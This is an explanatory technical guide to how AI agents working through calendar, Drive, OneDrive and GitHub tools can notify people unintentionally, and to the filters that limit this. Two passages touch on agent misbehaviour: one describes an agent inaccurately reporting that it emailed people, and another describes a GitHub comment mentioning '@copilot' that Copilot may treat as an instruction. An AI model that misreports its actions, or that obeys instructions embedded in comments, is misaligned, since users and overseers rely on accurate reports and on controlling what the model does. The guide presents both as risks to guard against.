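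Administrators can get a more complete record from the message trace in Exchange Online, the mail service behind Outlook in Microsoft 365. The trace lists messages by sender, recipient and time, and shows their delivery status. Because invitations travel as mail, it should include them, even those to Carlos and Dana outside the company. Running a trace requires administrator rights, which Lena's agent shouldn't have.

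An agent can't assume that an "accepted" response means someone has read the invitation. Outlook automatically accepts meeting requests on behalf of Microsoft 365 groups, and the server responds for meeting rooms.

### Whether the agent gets a warning

The agent can't switch the invitations off, so it needs information about them before it makes the call. The calendar tool's description can provide this if the developer included a warning.

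Microsoft's documentation makes this easy to miss. Graph has two reference pages for creating events, and only one has the sentence about invitations in its introduction. The other page, for creating an event in a chosen calendar, begins with the interface's ability to "create a new event in a calendar", then covers permissions and the request format. Its first example includes an attendee, but the introduction doesn't mention that she will get an email. A developer who bases a tool's description on that page could easily leave the warning out.

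Connectors that cover several calendar services can add to the confusion. Nylas' *How to create Microsoft calendar events* says that developers can control notifications "with one query parameter", but Nylas rejects the value `false` for Outlook, as its support staff confirm in *Understanding `notify_participants` in the Calendar and Events API*. The agent can at least tell from the resulting error that it can't add the attendees silently.

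A developer could prevent most surprises with one sentence in the tool's description: "Creating an event with attendees emails all of them, and no setting prevents this." The agent would then have a reason to check the attendee list with Lena first.

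## Google Drive and OneDrive: sharing a document and telling people about it

When an agent shares a document, the platform gives someone access to the file and can also email them about it. The email is optional because a colleague with access can open the file from a link in a chat message. An Outlook invitation is essential, since the meeting doesn't appear on an attendee's calendar until the invitation arrives. Google and Microsoft both let programs grant access to a file without sending an email.

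Whether to send the email depends on what the user wants. If Lena asks her agent to share a draft price list with Amir so he can check it by noon, Amir needs to hear about it. If she is preparing a folder for a project that starts next month, she may want to give everyone access now and tell them herself later.

### Google Drive emails people by default

Programs share a Google Drive file by calling permissions.create. The sendNotificationEmail parameter controls whether the recipient gets an email, and *Method*, Google's reference page for the function, gives its default as true when the recipient is a user or a group. The ordinary API for Google Calendar appears to have the opposite default. If a developer builds one connector for both services and leaves out both parameters, the assistant will email people when it shares files with them but not when it adds them to meetings.

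A second parameter, emailMessage, adds a plain-text note to the email. The recipient will probably think Lena wrote the note, so the agent should show it to her before sending it.

The caller can't turn off the email when transferring ownership of a file. Google also requires the caller to set a separate parameter, transferOwnership, "as an acknowledgement of the side effect" that the current owner becomes a writer, but it requires no such acknowledgement before emailing a whole group.

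Google's response contains only the new permission, so the agent needs its own record of whether it requested an email. If the connector chose the email setting, the agent may never have had that information.

Each call creates one permission, so sharing the price list with Amir, Beth, Carlos and Dana takes four calls and by default sends four emails. The agent should make the calls one at a time, because Google warns that it doesn't support simultaneous changes to one file's permissions and that only the last one takes effect. If the agent sends all four calls at once, some of the four may end up without access, and Google doesn't specify whether they would still get the email.

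### OneDrive reports emails that fail

Microsoft stores an individual's files in OneDrive and a team's files in SharePoint. Microsoft Graph uses the same action, invite, to share files from either. If its sendInvitation field is true, Microsoft sends each recipient a sharing link. Otherwise, it grants access "directly without sending a notification." The caller can include a message of up to 2,000 characters.

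This description suggests that leaving the field out shares the document without sending a notification. Microsoft gives the field's default as false in the version of the action for PowerShell, its command-line language, which supports that reading.

One call can name several recipients, and the reply is more informative than those of the calendar services. If some of the emails fail, Microsoft returns the code 207 Multi-Status instead of the usual 200 OK and attaches an error to each affected recipient. In Microsoft's example, a program shares a file with Helga and Robin. Both get permission to edit, but the email to Helga fails because the sender's account needs verification before it can send emails, so she has access to the file without having been notified. Emails can also fail because a mailbox quota is full or there are too many recipients at once.

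An agent that treats any code in the 200s as complete success would wrongly report that it had emailed both people. One that treats the 207 as a failure and repeats the whole call might email Robin twice. A better response is to tell the user that Helga has access but received no email.

The reply contains no explicit confirmation that the email to Robin was sent. The agent has to infer this from the lack of an error in his entry, which works only if it knows that it requested an email, because a silent share would produce no email errors either.

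### The companies' own tools for agents

Microsoft offers agents a separate set of tools called Work IQ, which is still in preview. The *Work IQ OneDrive reference (preview)* describes a sharing tool with the same sendInvitation field, but its default is true. The *Work IQ SharePoint reference (preview)* gives the same default for files and folders, and a similar one for lists, the small databases that teams keep in SharePoint. As with Google Calendar, the interface for ordinary programs apparently doesn't send emails by default, while the tools for agents do.

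The file-sharing tools also have a default message, "Here's the file we're collaborating on." If Lena's agent shares the price list with Carlos, who works for a client, without writing a message, Carlos will read that he and Lena are collaborating on her prices. Lena wouldn't see this message on an approval screen that shows only the values the agent supplied. Microsoft also warns that it may change the parameters of these preview tools. An agent should therefore set both the message and sendInvitation every time, even when the current defaults are suitable.

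Google is less clear about whether an agent can share a Drive file. When Google (2026) announced its Workspace tools for agents in May, it listed "permissions management" among the functions for Drive. But Google's guide *Configure the Drive MCP server* lists fifteen tools, and none shares a file with a named person. An agent can read a file's permissions and request access to a file. The guide still gives sharing files as an example of a sensitive action that needs the user's approval, perhaps because that passage covers all of Google's Workspace servers.

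An agent with these tools can still give people access to a document by creating it in a folder they can open. The create_file tool accepts the ID of a parent folder, and files in a shared folder normally inherit its permissions. Google lets the caller turn off inheritance for a new folder but describes no such option for a new file. If Lena asks for a note about Carlos's discount and the agent saves it in the folder she shares with his company, Carlos can read it. The call contains no recipient for Lena to notice, and the tool's reply doesn't include the permissions. The agent should check the folder's permissions before saving anything sensitive there.

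### Connectors that hide the choice

Many agents reach Google Drive through another company's connector, which may not pass on the notify parameter. Redwolf Sports Media (2024) described this problem in *How to disable sending notifications when sharing Google Drive folders?*, posted on the forum of Zapier, a service that automates tasks across apps. The company shared folders with its customers and sent them the links in its own branded messages. Google's additional email confused the customers. The company could choose not to notify anyone when sharing on Google's website, but found no such option in Zapier.

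A Zapier employee replied that there was none, "due to a limitation of the Google Drive API." But the API has a sendNotificationEmail parameter for this purpose, so the limitation was more likely in Zapier's connector. The employee suggested asking Zapier's support team to add the feature, and Zapier may have added it since December 2024.

An agent could easily make the same mistake. If its sharing tool has no notify parameter, it may tell Lena that Google doesn't allow silent sharing. The agent can truthfully say only that its own tool lacks the option. Lena could then share the file herself on Google's website, where the option exists.

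Tools from a single company can also handle the notification email differently. Composio, which supplies connectors to agent developers, documented one tool for sharing a Drive file and another for adding a member to a shared drive, a team's storage space. The shared-drive tool had fields for sending an email and for its text. The file tool had neither, so unless Composio's own code set the email parameter, Google would have followed its default and emailed each new person. Composio's *Google Drive* now marks the file tool as deprecated and directs developers to a newer one for creating permissions.

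A better example is *manage_drive_access*, a tool listed in Glama, a catalogue of MCP servers. The passage on side effects in its description warns that every action changes permissions and that the send_notification setting controls the emails. An agent that reads this knows before it acts that sharing can send a message, and which setting to change.

### Groups and whole companies

As with a calendar invitation, a single group address can reach hundreds of people. By default, Google notifies groups as well as individual users, so an agent that shares the price list with the sales team's address is also asking Google to notify the group. The call doesn't show how many people will get an email.

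Sharing a file with an entire company can send fewer emails than sharing it with a group. Google also lets a caller share a file with a "domain", meaning everyone with an account at the organisation, or with anyone at all. Google doesn't allow sendNotificationEmail for these requests, so they presumably send no emails. If Lena wants all her colleagues to be able to read the holiday schedule, her agent can share it with the domain, probably without alerting anyone. Sharing it with the all-staff mailing group would give much the same people access, but might also email all of them.

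Google's list of permissions shows a group as a single entry with its name and address but doesn't show how many people are in it, so a file with three entries might be open to thousands of people. People who join the group later will normally gain access without a new call. Before sharing with a group, the agent should ask the user whether they mean everyone in it.

### Comments, mentions and assigned items

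An agent can also alert people while it works inside a document. In the Google Docs editor, mentioning a colleague in a comment or assigning them the comment as a task normally sends them an email. People who have taken part in a discussion may also get notifications about new replies, depending on their settings.

Agents gained more of these functions recently. Google (2026) made comments generally available in the Docs API on 30 September and added them to its Docs tools for agents, which are still in preview, the next day. According to Google, an agent can now do the following:

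- add a comment and optionally give the email address of the person it is assigned to
- reply to a comment and assign the discussion to someone new
- insert a mention of a person into the document itself, using their email address.

None of these operations has a notify parameter, and Google's reference doesn't specify whether any of them sends an email. An agent should expect an assignment to send one, because its purpose is to ask someone to act. A mention in the document itself is harder to predict, because people also use mentions to list who attended a meeting. A trial with a test account would show which operations send an email.

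Mentions in the text of a comment are also uncertain because programs submit comments as plain text, according to Google's *Manage comments and replies*. If an agent types "@" followed by Amir's address, it might become a mention or remain ordinary text. Google's *REST Resource* page on comments describes two read-only fields in the Drive API that the agent can check, one listing the email addresses a comment mentions and the other giving the person it is assigned to. If Amir's address is in the list after the agent posts the comment, Google has recognised the mention, and the agent should assume that Amir may have had an alert. If the list is empty, the agent shouldn't tell Lena that it has asked Amir anything.

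The connector has to request these fields because the Drive API returns only the comment fields the caller requests. A connector that requests just the comment's ID and text leaves out the best available evidence of a mention.

Resolving comments can also notify people. In the Drive API, an agent can mark a comment as resolved only by posting a reply to it. If Lena asks her agent to resolve twenty old comments on the price list, it has to post twenty replies, and each might alert the people in that discussion. The agent should tell Lena this before it starts.

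Even if Amir gets no email about an assignment, he may learn of it through his own agent. When an agent looks up a file with Google's Drive tools, the record can include "follow-ups" for its user. According to Google, these include open comments assigned to that user and, if the user owns the file, open suggested edits. An agent can write its changes as suggestions, which leave the text unchanged until someone accepts them. If Beth owns the file, though, she has to deal with each suggestion, and her agent may bring it to her attention.

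Microsoft's simpler tools for Word let an agent add a comment or a reply, but the agent can supply only the text, with no field for a mention, an assigned person or a notification. If the agent writes "@Beth, please check these figures", Word may well store the name as ordinary characters, in which case Beth gets no alert. An agent that needs an answer from Beth should suggest that Lena contact her directly.

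### Asking for access contacts the owner

Google's Drive tools include request_access, which an agent can use when its user doesn't have permission to open a file. The request can succeed only if someone who can grant access hears about it, so the agent should treat this tool as a way of sending a message.

An access request can reveal something the user would rather keep private, though the agent may treat it as a routine step in reading a document. Suppose Lena asks an agent to summarise everything about next year's budget, and it finds a link to a file called "Sales team restructuring" that it can't open. If it requests access, the file's owner learns that Lena has the link and wants to read the file. Lena might have preferred to keep that to herself, or to ask in person. Even if the owner refuses the request, they still know about her interest. The agent should finish the summary with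 the files it can read and let Lena decide whether to ask for the other one.

### Who has access and who was told

After sharing a file, an agent can check its permissions. For each one, Google returns details such as the role, the type of recipient, their name and email address, and any expiry date, but not when the person gained access or whether they received an email. If Lena asks whether Dana knows about the price list, the agent can tell her only that Dana can open it.

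An entry for a pending owner is better evidence, because callers can't turn off the email for ownership transfers. Google marks someone as a pending owner when they have been asked to take ownership of a file and haven't yet accepted, so they have probably received that email.

The file record that Google's Drive tools return includes the time when someone shared the file with the requester, but not when they shared it with other people. So Amir's agent can find out when Amir got access, but Lena's agent can't.

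Administrators can learn more from the Drive and Microsoft 365 audit logs, which record who changed access to a file and when, including the missing date. A sharing entry doesn't prove that an email was sent, because sharing a file without a notification changes access in the same way. Google's Calendar log is more useful because it has a separate type of entry for notifications. Google also lists "agent attribution" among its controls for administrators, which may help them distinguish what Lena shared from what her agent shared.

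Microsoft promises administrators "full tracing of tool calls for audits and troubleshooting." If the trace includes parameters, an administrator could see whether the agent set sendInvitation to false. If the agent left the field out, the administrator would need to know the default when the call was made.

Microsoft may also have a record of the email. The invite action can return an error when the current user has no mailbox or when a mailbox quota is full, which suggests that at least some sharing emails go through Exchange. If so, the message trace that lists Outlook invitations should list them too.

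### Taking access back

If the agent shares the price list with the wrong Carlos, removing his permission stops him from opening the file, unless he has access another way, but the email stays in his inbox. He can still read any note the agent added, and will probably see Lena's name and the file's title. If he clicks the link, he may be able to request access, and Lena could then get a message about his request.

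Removing one entry may not end his access. He could belong to a group that has its own entry, or the file might be open to anyone with the link, which the email gave him. The agent should read the full list again after removing him. It can't recover a copy he has already downloaded.

Deleting a comment has similar limits. The Drive API marks the comment as deleted and stops returning its text, but an email that quoted the comment still contains it. Lena's agent can no longer look up what it wrote, and the recipient may have the only remaining copy.

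Some agents can't take access back. Microsoft's OneDrive and SharePoint tools for agents include ways to share files, but none of the tools Microsoft lists removes a person's access or shows the current permissions. An agent limited to these tools could end Carlos's access only by a drastic step such as deleting the file, which would also take it away from everyone else. It should tell Lena about the mistake at once so she can remove him.

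A call meant to share a file can also accidentally remove other people's access to it. The invite action in Microsoft Graph has a retainInheritedPermissions field, which is true by default. If a program sets it to false the first time it shares a file, Microsoft removes all the existing permissions. Lena's agent could give Dana access and, in the same call, remove Amir's and Beth's. Microsoft's description of the field doesn't mention notifying people who lose access, so they may find out only when they next try to open the file.

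For a sensitive file, the agent can reduce these risks by granting access without sending a notification email. It can then show Lena each recipient's name and address, and she can send the link herself after checking them. A wrong recipient would still have access for a short time, but would not receive an email pointing to the file.

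## GitHub: mentions, review requests and code owners

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. An issue is a numbered discussion thread in a repository, usually about a bug or a request. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into the project's code, and has its own discussion thread.

GitHub finds mentions in plain text, so "@amir" in an agent's comment has the same effect as "@amir" in a person's. This makes GitHub more predictable than Google Docs, where an agent that types "@" and a name in a comment may produce either a mention or ordinary characters.

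### Recipients the agent names

GitHub has had mentions since 2011. According to GitHub's *Mention @somebody. They're notified* (2011), a person mentioned in an issue or pull request is notified and subscribed to later updates, so one mention can lead to dozens of messages. They can unsubscribe, but a new mention starts the notifications again, according to GitHub's *About notifications*.

An agent can also mention a team, such as "@acme/engineering". GitHub then subscribes every member of the team and also notifies the members of any smaller teams beneath it. The organisation decides who is in each team. An agent that submits finished text doesn't see the list of matching people and teams that the website shows when someone types @, so it should look up the name first.

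Assigning someone to an issue or pull request also subscribes them to it, and so, in effect, does requesting their review. On its reference page for review requests, GitHub warns developers that the "endpoint triggers notifications." GitHub documents no notify parameter for mentions, assignments or review requests, so the agent can only choose whether to name the person.

The agent's activity can also bring its own user more notifications. By default, GitHub subscribes people to threads that they open, comment on or close. If Lena's agent works through her account and comments on thirty old issues, she will start getting updates about all thirty.

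A mention can also prompt another agent to act, such as Copilot, GitHub's own coding agent. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), Copilot changes its pull requests when someone with write access mentions "@copilot" in a comment. If Lena has write access and her agent writes "@copilot suggested this fix" on one of those pull requests, Copilot may treat the comment as an instruction.

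### Recipients the repository's settings choose

Many repositories contain a file called CODEOWNERS, which lists the people or teams responsible for each part of the code. When an agent opens a pull request that changes those parts, GitHub automatically requests a review from their owners, even though the agent's call doesn't name them.

Each line of a CODEOWNERS file has a pattern followed by one or more owners. The pattern `*` covers every file, `*.js` covers JavaScript files and `/billing/` covers a folder. If several lines match the same file, only the last one counts, according to GitHub's *About code owners*. A project can therefore name default owners at the top and give particular folders to other people further down. A later line with no owner exempts the files it matches.

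Stored rules are usually the hardest source of recipients for an agent to predict, but the code owner rules are in the repository's CODEOWNERS file, which an agent with access to the code can normally read. Before opening a pull request, the agent can match each changed file against the patterns in CODEOWNERS and list the owners. It should use the copy on the base branch, the branch the pull request would change, because editing the file within the pull request doesn't affect who gets the review request.

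The agent's list may still include people GitHub won't request a review from. GitHub skips lines with invalid syntax in the CODEOWNERS file, and it assigns no owner if the named user or team doesn't exist or lacks write access. OpenReplay, which makes software for web developers, notes that the pull request shows no warning when this happens. An agent can check by requesting the file's errors from GitHub.

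The number of owners notified depends on how widely the agent edits. Renaming one function might change sixty files that belong to eight teams, and a single pull request would then send review requests to all eight. If Lena only wanted the name changed in her own team's code, the other teams on the list of owners are a good sign that the agent edited more than she wanted.

An agent can delay review requests to code owners by opening a draft, which is a pull request marked as unfinished. GitHub doesn't ask code owners to review drafts, but it notifies them when someone marks the draft as ready. Changing the pull request back into a draft doesn't unsubscribe anyone.

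Copilot opens a draft pull request when it starts a task, and requests a review from the person who delegated the task when it finishes. Drafts aren't private, though. Copilot used to take the user's original prompt as the draft's first title, so anyone who could see the pull request could read an instruction that the user had written for an agent. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (October 2025) announced the change that ended this practice.

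People watching a repository can be notified of a new pull request even if nobody has mentioned them and they own none of the code. They may follow all activity or only certain kinds, such as issues or releases. Some didn't choose to watch the repository, because GitHub's setting for automatically watching repositories and teams that people join is on by default. The agent can't exclude watchers from these notifications. The repository's watcher count roughly indicates the possible audience, but it doesn't show how many watchers follow pull requests.

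### Code terms that are also usernames

Java annotations such as @Override, Python decorators such as @property, and many JavaScript package names, such as @angular/core, start with an @ sign. The package names also look like GitHub's format for a team within an organisation. If an agent writes one of these in a comment as ordinary text, GitHub may treat it as a mention of the user or team with that name.

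A programmer tested this by registering two Java annotations, FunctionalInterface and RestController, as GitHub usernames. According to *Java annotations as GitHub names* (2015), the accounts received notifications from strangers' work on at least fifteen projects, including two parts of Eclipse, a widely used programming tool. Other people had already taken 25 of the annotation names the programmer checked, including Override, Service and Deprecated. The programmer enjoyed the notifications, which led to new code on interesting topics, but someone who registered a common word years ago for other reasons may not enjoy them.

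The alerts came from comments, issues and commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to each saved set of changes), and apparently not from the code itself. An agent can therefore add @Override to code without alerting anyone, but writing "@Override" in the pull request's description might alert someone. The post links to an example for fifteen projects. Ten of the examples involved commit messages, which no longer cause notifications, and five involved issues or comments, which still do.

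GitHub's *Basic writing and formatting syntax* says that a mention notifies only people who can read the repository and, if an organisation owns it, only members of that organisation. A stray "@Service" in a company's private repository should therefore not notify a stranger, though it could notify a colleague with that username. In a public repository owned by an individual, it could notify any GitHub user with that username.

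The agent can avoid accidental mentions by putting code terms between backticks, so that GitHub displays them as code. It should do the same with error messages and other text it copies into a comment, since these often contain annotations. Some software automatically disables mentions in an agent's text.

### References to other projects' issues

An agent's pull request can show up in another project's issue thread without mentioning anyone there. Suppose Lena's company uses a free software library with a known bug. Her agent writes a workaround, and its pull request description links to the library's issue about the bug. GitHub then adds an entry to that issue's timeline, the list of everything that has happened in the thread.

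According to GitHub's *Issue event types*, this "cross-referenced" entry includes who added the reference, when, and from which issue or pull request. The entry shows Lena's username, and if her repository is public, the library's developers can follow the link back to her pull request. They may not get a message, since GitHub's general guide to notifications doesn't list references among the reasons for subscribing someone, but anyone who reads the issue can see the entry.

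References to issues in commit messages can cause more clutter. Git, the system GitHub is built on, lets people copy a project with all its commits, and GitHub may add an entry to a referenced issue each time someone uploads the commit to another copy. In *Forbidding @username in commits*, a discussion among developers of the compiler project LLVM, one participant describes a bot that the Rust programming language project uses to warn about such references. Without the bot, the entries could pile up until GitHub hid the actual discussion by default.

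If a commit message contains "fixes #12", GitHub can close issue 12 when the commit becomes part of the project. GitHub may then notify the issue's subscribers, even if the agent never commented on it. An agent that isn't sure it has solved the whole problem should write "related to #12" instead.

### Later edits and commit messages

GitHub also notifies people when someone edits a comment to mention them. If an agent writes "@sam-lee" when it means "@sam-leigh" and then corrects the comment, both people may get a notification. The agent should tell Lena about both mentions, because the corrected comment shows only the second.

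Until late 2025, mentioning someone in a commit message alerted them just as a comment would, and the alerts could continue for years. The developer who started the LLVM discussion complained of getting an email whenever anyone uploaded a commit containing the developer's username to another copy of the project, long after the original pull request had been merged. Another participant had blocked someone on GitHub because that seemed the only way to stop the emails.

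LLVM adopted a policy against putting @usernames in commit messages. Soon afterwards, GitHub's *Removing notifications for @mentions in commit messages* (2025) announced that these mentions would no longer trigger notifications from 8 December 2025, though mentions in issues, pull requests and discussions still would. One LLVM developer suggested testing the change and then probably dropping the policy.

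An agent should still leave the @ sign out of commit messages. At LLVM, a pull request's description becomes the commit message when the project accepts the change, so an @mention there has already notified someone by then. The commit may also end up on another code-hosting service, where the same username could belong to somebody else and GitHub's new rule doesn't apply.

### One pull request and seven recipients

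Suppose Lena asks her agent to fix a rounding error in her company's invoices. The agent changes three files in the billing folder, which CODEOWNERS assigns to a team of five: Amir, Beth, Farah, Goran and Hana. It opens an ordinary pull request rather than a draft. In the description, it copies the line "as @jonas suggested" from an old comment. Jonas moved to another department last year, but he still belongs to the organisation and can read the repository. Beth and Kim watch all activity in the repository.

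| Who hears about it | Why | Who or what chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Amir, Beth, Farah, Goran and Hana | GitHub asks their team for a review | The CODEOWNERS file |
| Jonas | The description mentions him | The agent, by copying the line |
| Kim | Kim watches the repository | Kim's own settings |

That makes seven people, assuming they all have notifications switched on and the team uses GitHub's ordinary settings. Beth is on the list for two reasons. The call that opened the pull request had no field naming any of the seven, and its text named only Jonas. Someone approving the call could have spotted his name but would have had to read CODEOWNERS to find the billing team.

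Lena may not be notified. GitHub subscribes her to the pull request because it came from her account, but it emails people about their own activity only if they choose that option. If she hasn't, seven people could learn about the proposed change to the invoices before she does.

If the agent had opened the pull request as a draft, GitHub would not have notified the billing team yet. It probably would still have notified Jonas and Kim, because the exception for drafts covers only automatic review requests to code owners. The agent would still have needed to remove the @ sign from Jonas's name to avoid notifying him.

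The team's own settings could also reduce the number of notifications. GitHub's *Managing code review settings for your team* describes an option that stops GitHub from notifying the whole team if someone has also requested a review from a specific member. GitHub's *Team member pull request review notifications can be configured independently* (2021) says GitHub offers the option on its own for similar cases, where the team must review the code but the contributor already knows which member should do it.

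To benefit from this, Lena's agent could open a draft pull request, request Beth's review, and then mark the draft as ready. If it opens an ordinary pull request instead, GitHub may notify all five before the agent requests Beth's review. GitHub doesn't describe this sequence, so it would be worth trying with a test team first.

A team can also turn on automatic assignment, which replaces the team's name on the pull request with some of its members, chosen in turn, for example. With both options on, GitHub should notify only the members it picks. Only the team's maintainers and the organisation's owners can change these settings, so the agent should use five as its estimate unless Lena knows otherwise.

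### What the timeline proves

GitHub gives agents a better record than the calendar and document services do. After opening the pull request, Lena's agent can read its timeline, which includes these types of event:

- **mentioned**, when someone's name appears in the text with an @ sign
- **subscribed**, when someone starts receiving notifications about the thread
- **assigned**, with the person assigned
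- **review_requested**, with the requested reviewer and the person who made the request.

To read the timeline, the agent needs only permission to read issues or pull requests, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for timeline events*. It doesn't need to log in if the repository is public. GitHub suggests using the timeline to "determine who should be notified of issue comments", which is close to what Lena's agent has to find out.

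In the example, the agent should find a review request for the billing team and a "mentioned" event for Jonas. The "mentioned" event would show that GitHub had treated his name as a mention rather than ordinary text. The agent could then tell Lena that the description mentioned Jonas by mistake, even if it hadn't noticed the @ sign when it copied the line.

In a "mentioned" event, the "actor" field names the person mentioned, while in most other events it names the person who did something. A note in Debian's *issues_events.go*, part of a code library for working with GitHub, describes the author of the mention as "someone unspecified". So an agent that searches the timeline for events with Lena as the actor will miss the mention of Jonas. The event's standard fields also don't identify the comment that contained the mention, so in a busy thread the agent has to compare the event's time with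 the times of its own edits.

An agent can also miss recent events in a long thread. GitHub returns thirty events at a time by default, or up to a hundred on request, and its sample response lists the oldest first. If the agent comments on an issue with two hundred events and reads only the first page, it won't see the effects of its own comment.

The timeline also doesn't show whether anyone received an email. GitHub's *Configuring notifications* explains that people can get notifications by email, in an inbox on the website, or both, and can ignore a repository completely. They can also turn on phone alerts for mentions, assignments and review requests. Some organisations allow emails only to approved company domains, so a member who hasn't verified such an address gets no emails from them. A "mentioned" event is strong evidence that GitHub had a reason to notify Jonas, but his settings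 determine what reached him.

GitHub sometimes changes these settings itself. In August 2026, it withdrew an option for customising notifications about a single thread and gave some people an ordinary subscription instead, so an agent's comment could have alerted more people than it would have before the change. GitHub restored the option after complaints, and its *Update (August 14, 2026): Pausing the custom thread subscriptions deprecation* (2026) said that people's earlier choices should return.

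The timeline can also leave people out. Kim watches the whole repository but hasn't subscribed to this pull request, so there is no reason to expect an event with Kim's name. A review request to a team doesn't necessarily list its five members either, but the timeline shows when GitHub has automatically assigned the review to some of them.

The agent can read GitHub's timeline, unlike Google Calendar's audit log, but the timeline records the events that trigger notifications, not the notifications themselves. Lena's agent can accurately report, "I requested a review from the billing team and mentioned Jonas, so GitHub has probably notified them," but it shouldn't say that it has emailed six people.

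People who receive a GitHub notification know more about it than the agent whose edit triggered it. Since 2016, the footer of each notification email has stated why the person received it, such as a mention of them or their team, according to GitHub's *Improvements to Notification Emails* (2016). The inbox on the website has similar labels. Anyone who needs to know whether someone got an email can ask that person.

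### Deleted comments and leftover notifications

As with Google Docs, deleting a comment doesn't recall the emails that quote it. If Lena's agent pastes a customer's password into a comment and deletes the comment a minute later, it should still tell Lena at once so she can have the password changed.

Recipients can also reply by email, and GitHub posts the reply in the thread. Jonas might write "Why am I getting this?" expecting only Lena to read it, but everyone following the pull request would see it.

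GitHub has kept notifications on its website for five months unless the recipient saves them. In April 2026, it announced in *Changes to notification retention and archived repository watches* that it would reduce this to three months. The change doesn't affect emails. Once the period ends, Jonas's GitHub inbox may no longer show that he got an alert, even if he still has the email.

In 2025, some notifications had the opposite problem and wouldn't go away. Scammers posing as a funding programme for software developers used mentions to send people to fake websites. *In Depth Look at GitHub Funding Phishing Scams* explains that mass mentions let them reach many people cheaply, through messages that came from GitHub. Deleting the spam accounts and repositories removed the posts, but some recipients still had an unread mark they couldn't clear.

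Moore (2025), in *How to Clear Ghost Notifications on GitHub*, found that ghost notifications couldn't be cleared on the website but could be cleared with a request to GitHub's API. *How to Clear Notifications from Spam Accounts on GitHub* (2025) quotes a reply in which GitHub's support staff acknowledged the fault and suggested a similar workaround. In December, GitHub announced a fix in *Notifications triggered by spam accounts are now correctly hidden* (2025) and said it had cleaned up close to six million notifications.

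The fix covers accounts and repositories that GitHub has marked as spam. Moore had described the fault as affecting deleted accounts and repositories in general, with spam as one example. So an agent that mentions colleagues in a test repository and then deletes it might still leave them with an alert they can't open or clear. The agent should keep the repository until they have dealt with the alerts, or test without mentioning anyone.

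## Filters that stop an agent's text from alerting people

Using ordinary software to check a comment before GitHub receives it is more reliable than relying on an agent to remove the @ sign from every name it copies. Two widely used bots had such checks before AI agents started writing comments.

### What update bots do with release notes

Most software relies on libraries that other people maintain. GitHub's Dependabot and its competitor Renovate check for new versions of those libraries. When a bot finds one, it opens a pull request to update the project and copies the release notes into the description so that developers can see what changed. Release notes often mention contributors by username and link to the issues behind each change. Without a filter, someone who fixed one bug could get alerts from many unrelated projects as they update the library.

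Both bots break up mentions by putting a zero-width space, an invisible character, between the @ sign and the name. The name looks the same to readers, but GitHub no longer finds a username directly after the @ sign. Dependabot has a separate pattern for finding team mentions.

Links need different treatment, because they leave cross-references in other projects' threads. A pull request in Rich, a Python library, collected many cross-references because Rich's release notes linked to it and Renovate copied the link into other projects. Dependabot avoided this by replacing github.com in the links with the address of a redirection service. GitHub didn't recognise the new address as an issue or pull request, but anyone who clicked it still reached the right page.

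Renovate later adopted the same method with its own redirection service. *refactor(github): use `redirect.github.com`* (RahulGautamSingh, 2024) then switched Renovate to an address on GitHub's own domain. Only a link's destination has to change, so its visible text can stay the same.

Filters like these depend on patterns that distinguish mentions from other uses of the @ sign. *fix* (2024) corrected the pattern in a tool that turns mentions into links to GitHub profiles, because it also matched package names and email addresses. A pattern that is too narrow lets some mentions through.

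According to Rust Forge's *No Mentions (in commits)*, the Rust programming language project has a bot that posts a warning on a pull request if the commit messages contain mentions. The bot leaves the correction to the author, which keeps the author in control if they read the warning in time. GitHub has since stopped sending alerts for mentions in commit messages, but the method would suit other texts.

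### A separate job edits the agent's comment

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs AI agents on a repository automatically, for example to answer new issues. A developer describes the task in a file and lists the kinds of change the agent may request, which GitHub calls safe outputs. One concern in *Under the hood*, GitHub's article on the system's design, is that an agent could suddenly add noisy comments to every open issue.

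The agent can read the repository but can't change it. To comment on an issue, it calls a tool named add_comment with the text of the comment. The tool checks the request against basic limits, saves it to a file and returns "success", although nothing has appeared on GitHub yet. After the agent finishes, a separate job with permission to write comments opens the file, looks up whom the agent may mention, edits the text and posts it.

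According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the reference for developers, the job puts backticks around any mention that isn't allowed. A test case in GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft from October, shows a space after the @ sign instead. Either change should prevent the alert.

By default, the agent may mention people in the first two groups below. The developer can add the other two.

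| Setting | Default | Whom the agent may mention |
|---|---|---|
| allowed-collaborators | On | Collaborators on the repository that receives the comment |
| allow-context | On | People connected with the event that started the workflow, such as the issue's author and assignees |
| allowed | Nobody | Users and bots that the developer lists by name |
| allowed-teams | Nobody | Individual members of the teams that the developer lists, except bots |

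The developer can also set "mentions" to false, which makes the job put backticks around every mention. It is less clear whether someone who has only commented on the issue counts as connected with it. The specification refers to looking up comment authors, which suggests they might. But its add_comment entry is narrower than the reference and exempts only the issue's author and names the developer has configured. A developer who needs a particular person to get alerts should list them.

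Suppose Lena maintains a free invoicing library in her own public repository, with Amir as a collaborator. A user called rosa-k reports a bug, which starts the workflow, and the agent proposes this comment:

```
Thanks, @rosa-k. InvoiceTotal.java needs an @Override annotation.
@amir fixed a similar bug in May, and @tomas-w suggested the same
change in another project.
```

Tomas has no connection with Lena's repository. Under the default settings in the reference, the job should post this:

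```
Thanks, @rosa-k. InvoiceTotal.java needs an `@Override` annotation.
@amir fixed a similar bug in May, and `@tomas-w` suggested the same
change in another project.
```

The job can keep @Override from alerting anyone without recognizing it as a Java term, because it only has to find that no allowed person has that username. By default, the job also adds a footer that names the workflow and links to the run, so Rosa can see that an AI wrote the comment.

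Amir still gets an alert, although the comment doesn't ask him to do anything, because the filter checks who he is and not why the agent mentioned him. Jonas, the former colleague whose name Lena's agent copied into a pull request, might have been alerted too. He can still read the company's repository, so he may well count as a collaborator. The default settings mainly protect strangers, but a developer can also protect uninvolved colleagues by turning off allowed-collaborators and listing the people who should get alerts.

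To name someone without alerting them, an agent should put the name in backticks itself, because the job leaves code unchanged. The update bots' method of adding a zero-width space may not work here, because the specification requires the job to delete those spaces before it checks mentions. "@amir" with a hidden space would become an ordinary mention again, and Amir would be alerted because he is a collaborator.

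### How many mentions get through

The filter allows up to 50 mentions per message by default, but the add_comment tool rejects any comment with more than ten and returns an error with an instruction to reduce the number. The tool counts mentions before the other job edits them, so names that would have ended up in backticks apparently count too. An agent that pastes fifteen contributors' names into a comment as mentions would get an error, even if the filter would have stopped those mentions from alerting anyone.

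This refusal lets the agent correct its text before anyone gets an alert. The agent also learns about the limit in advance from the tool's description. For example, the description in an issue-sorting workflow at Apache, the open-source software foundation, includes the ten-mention limit.

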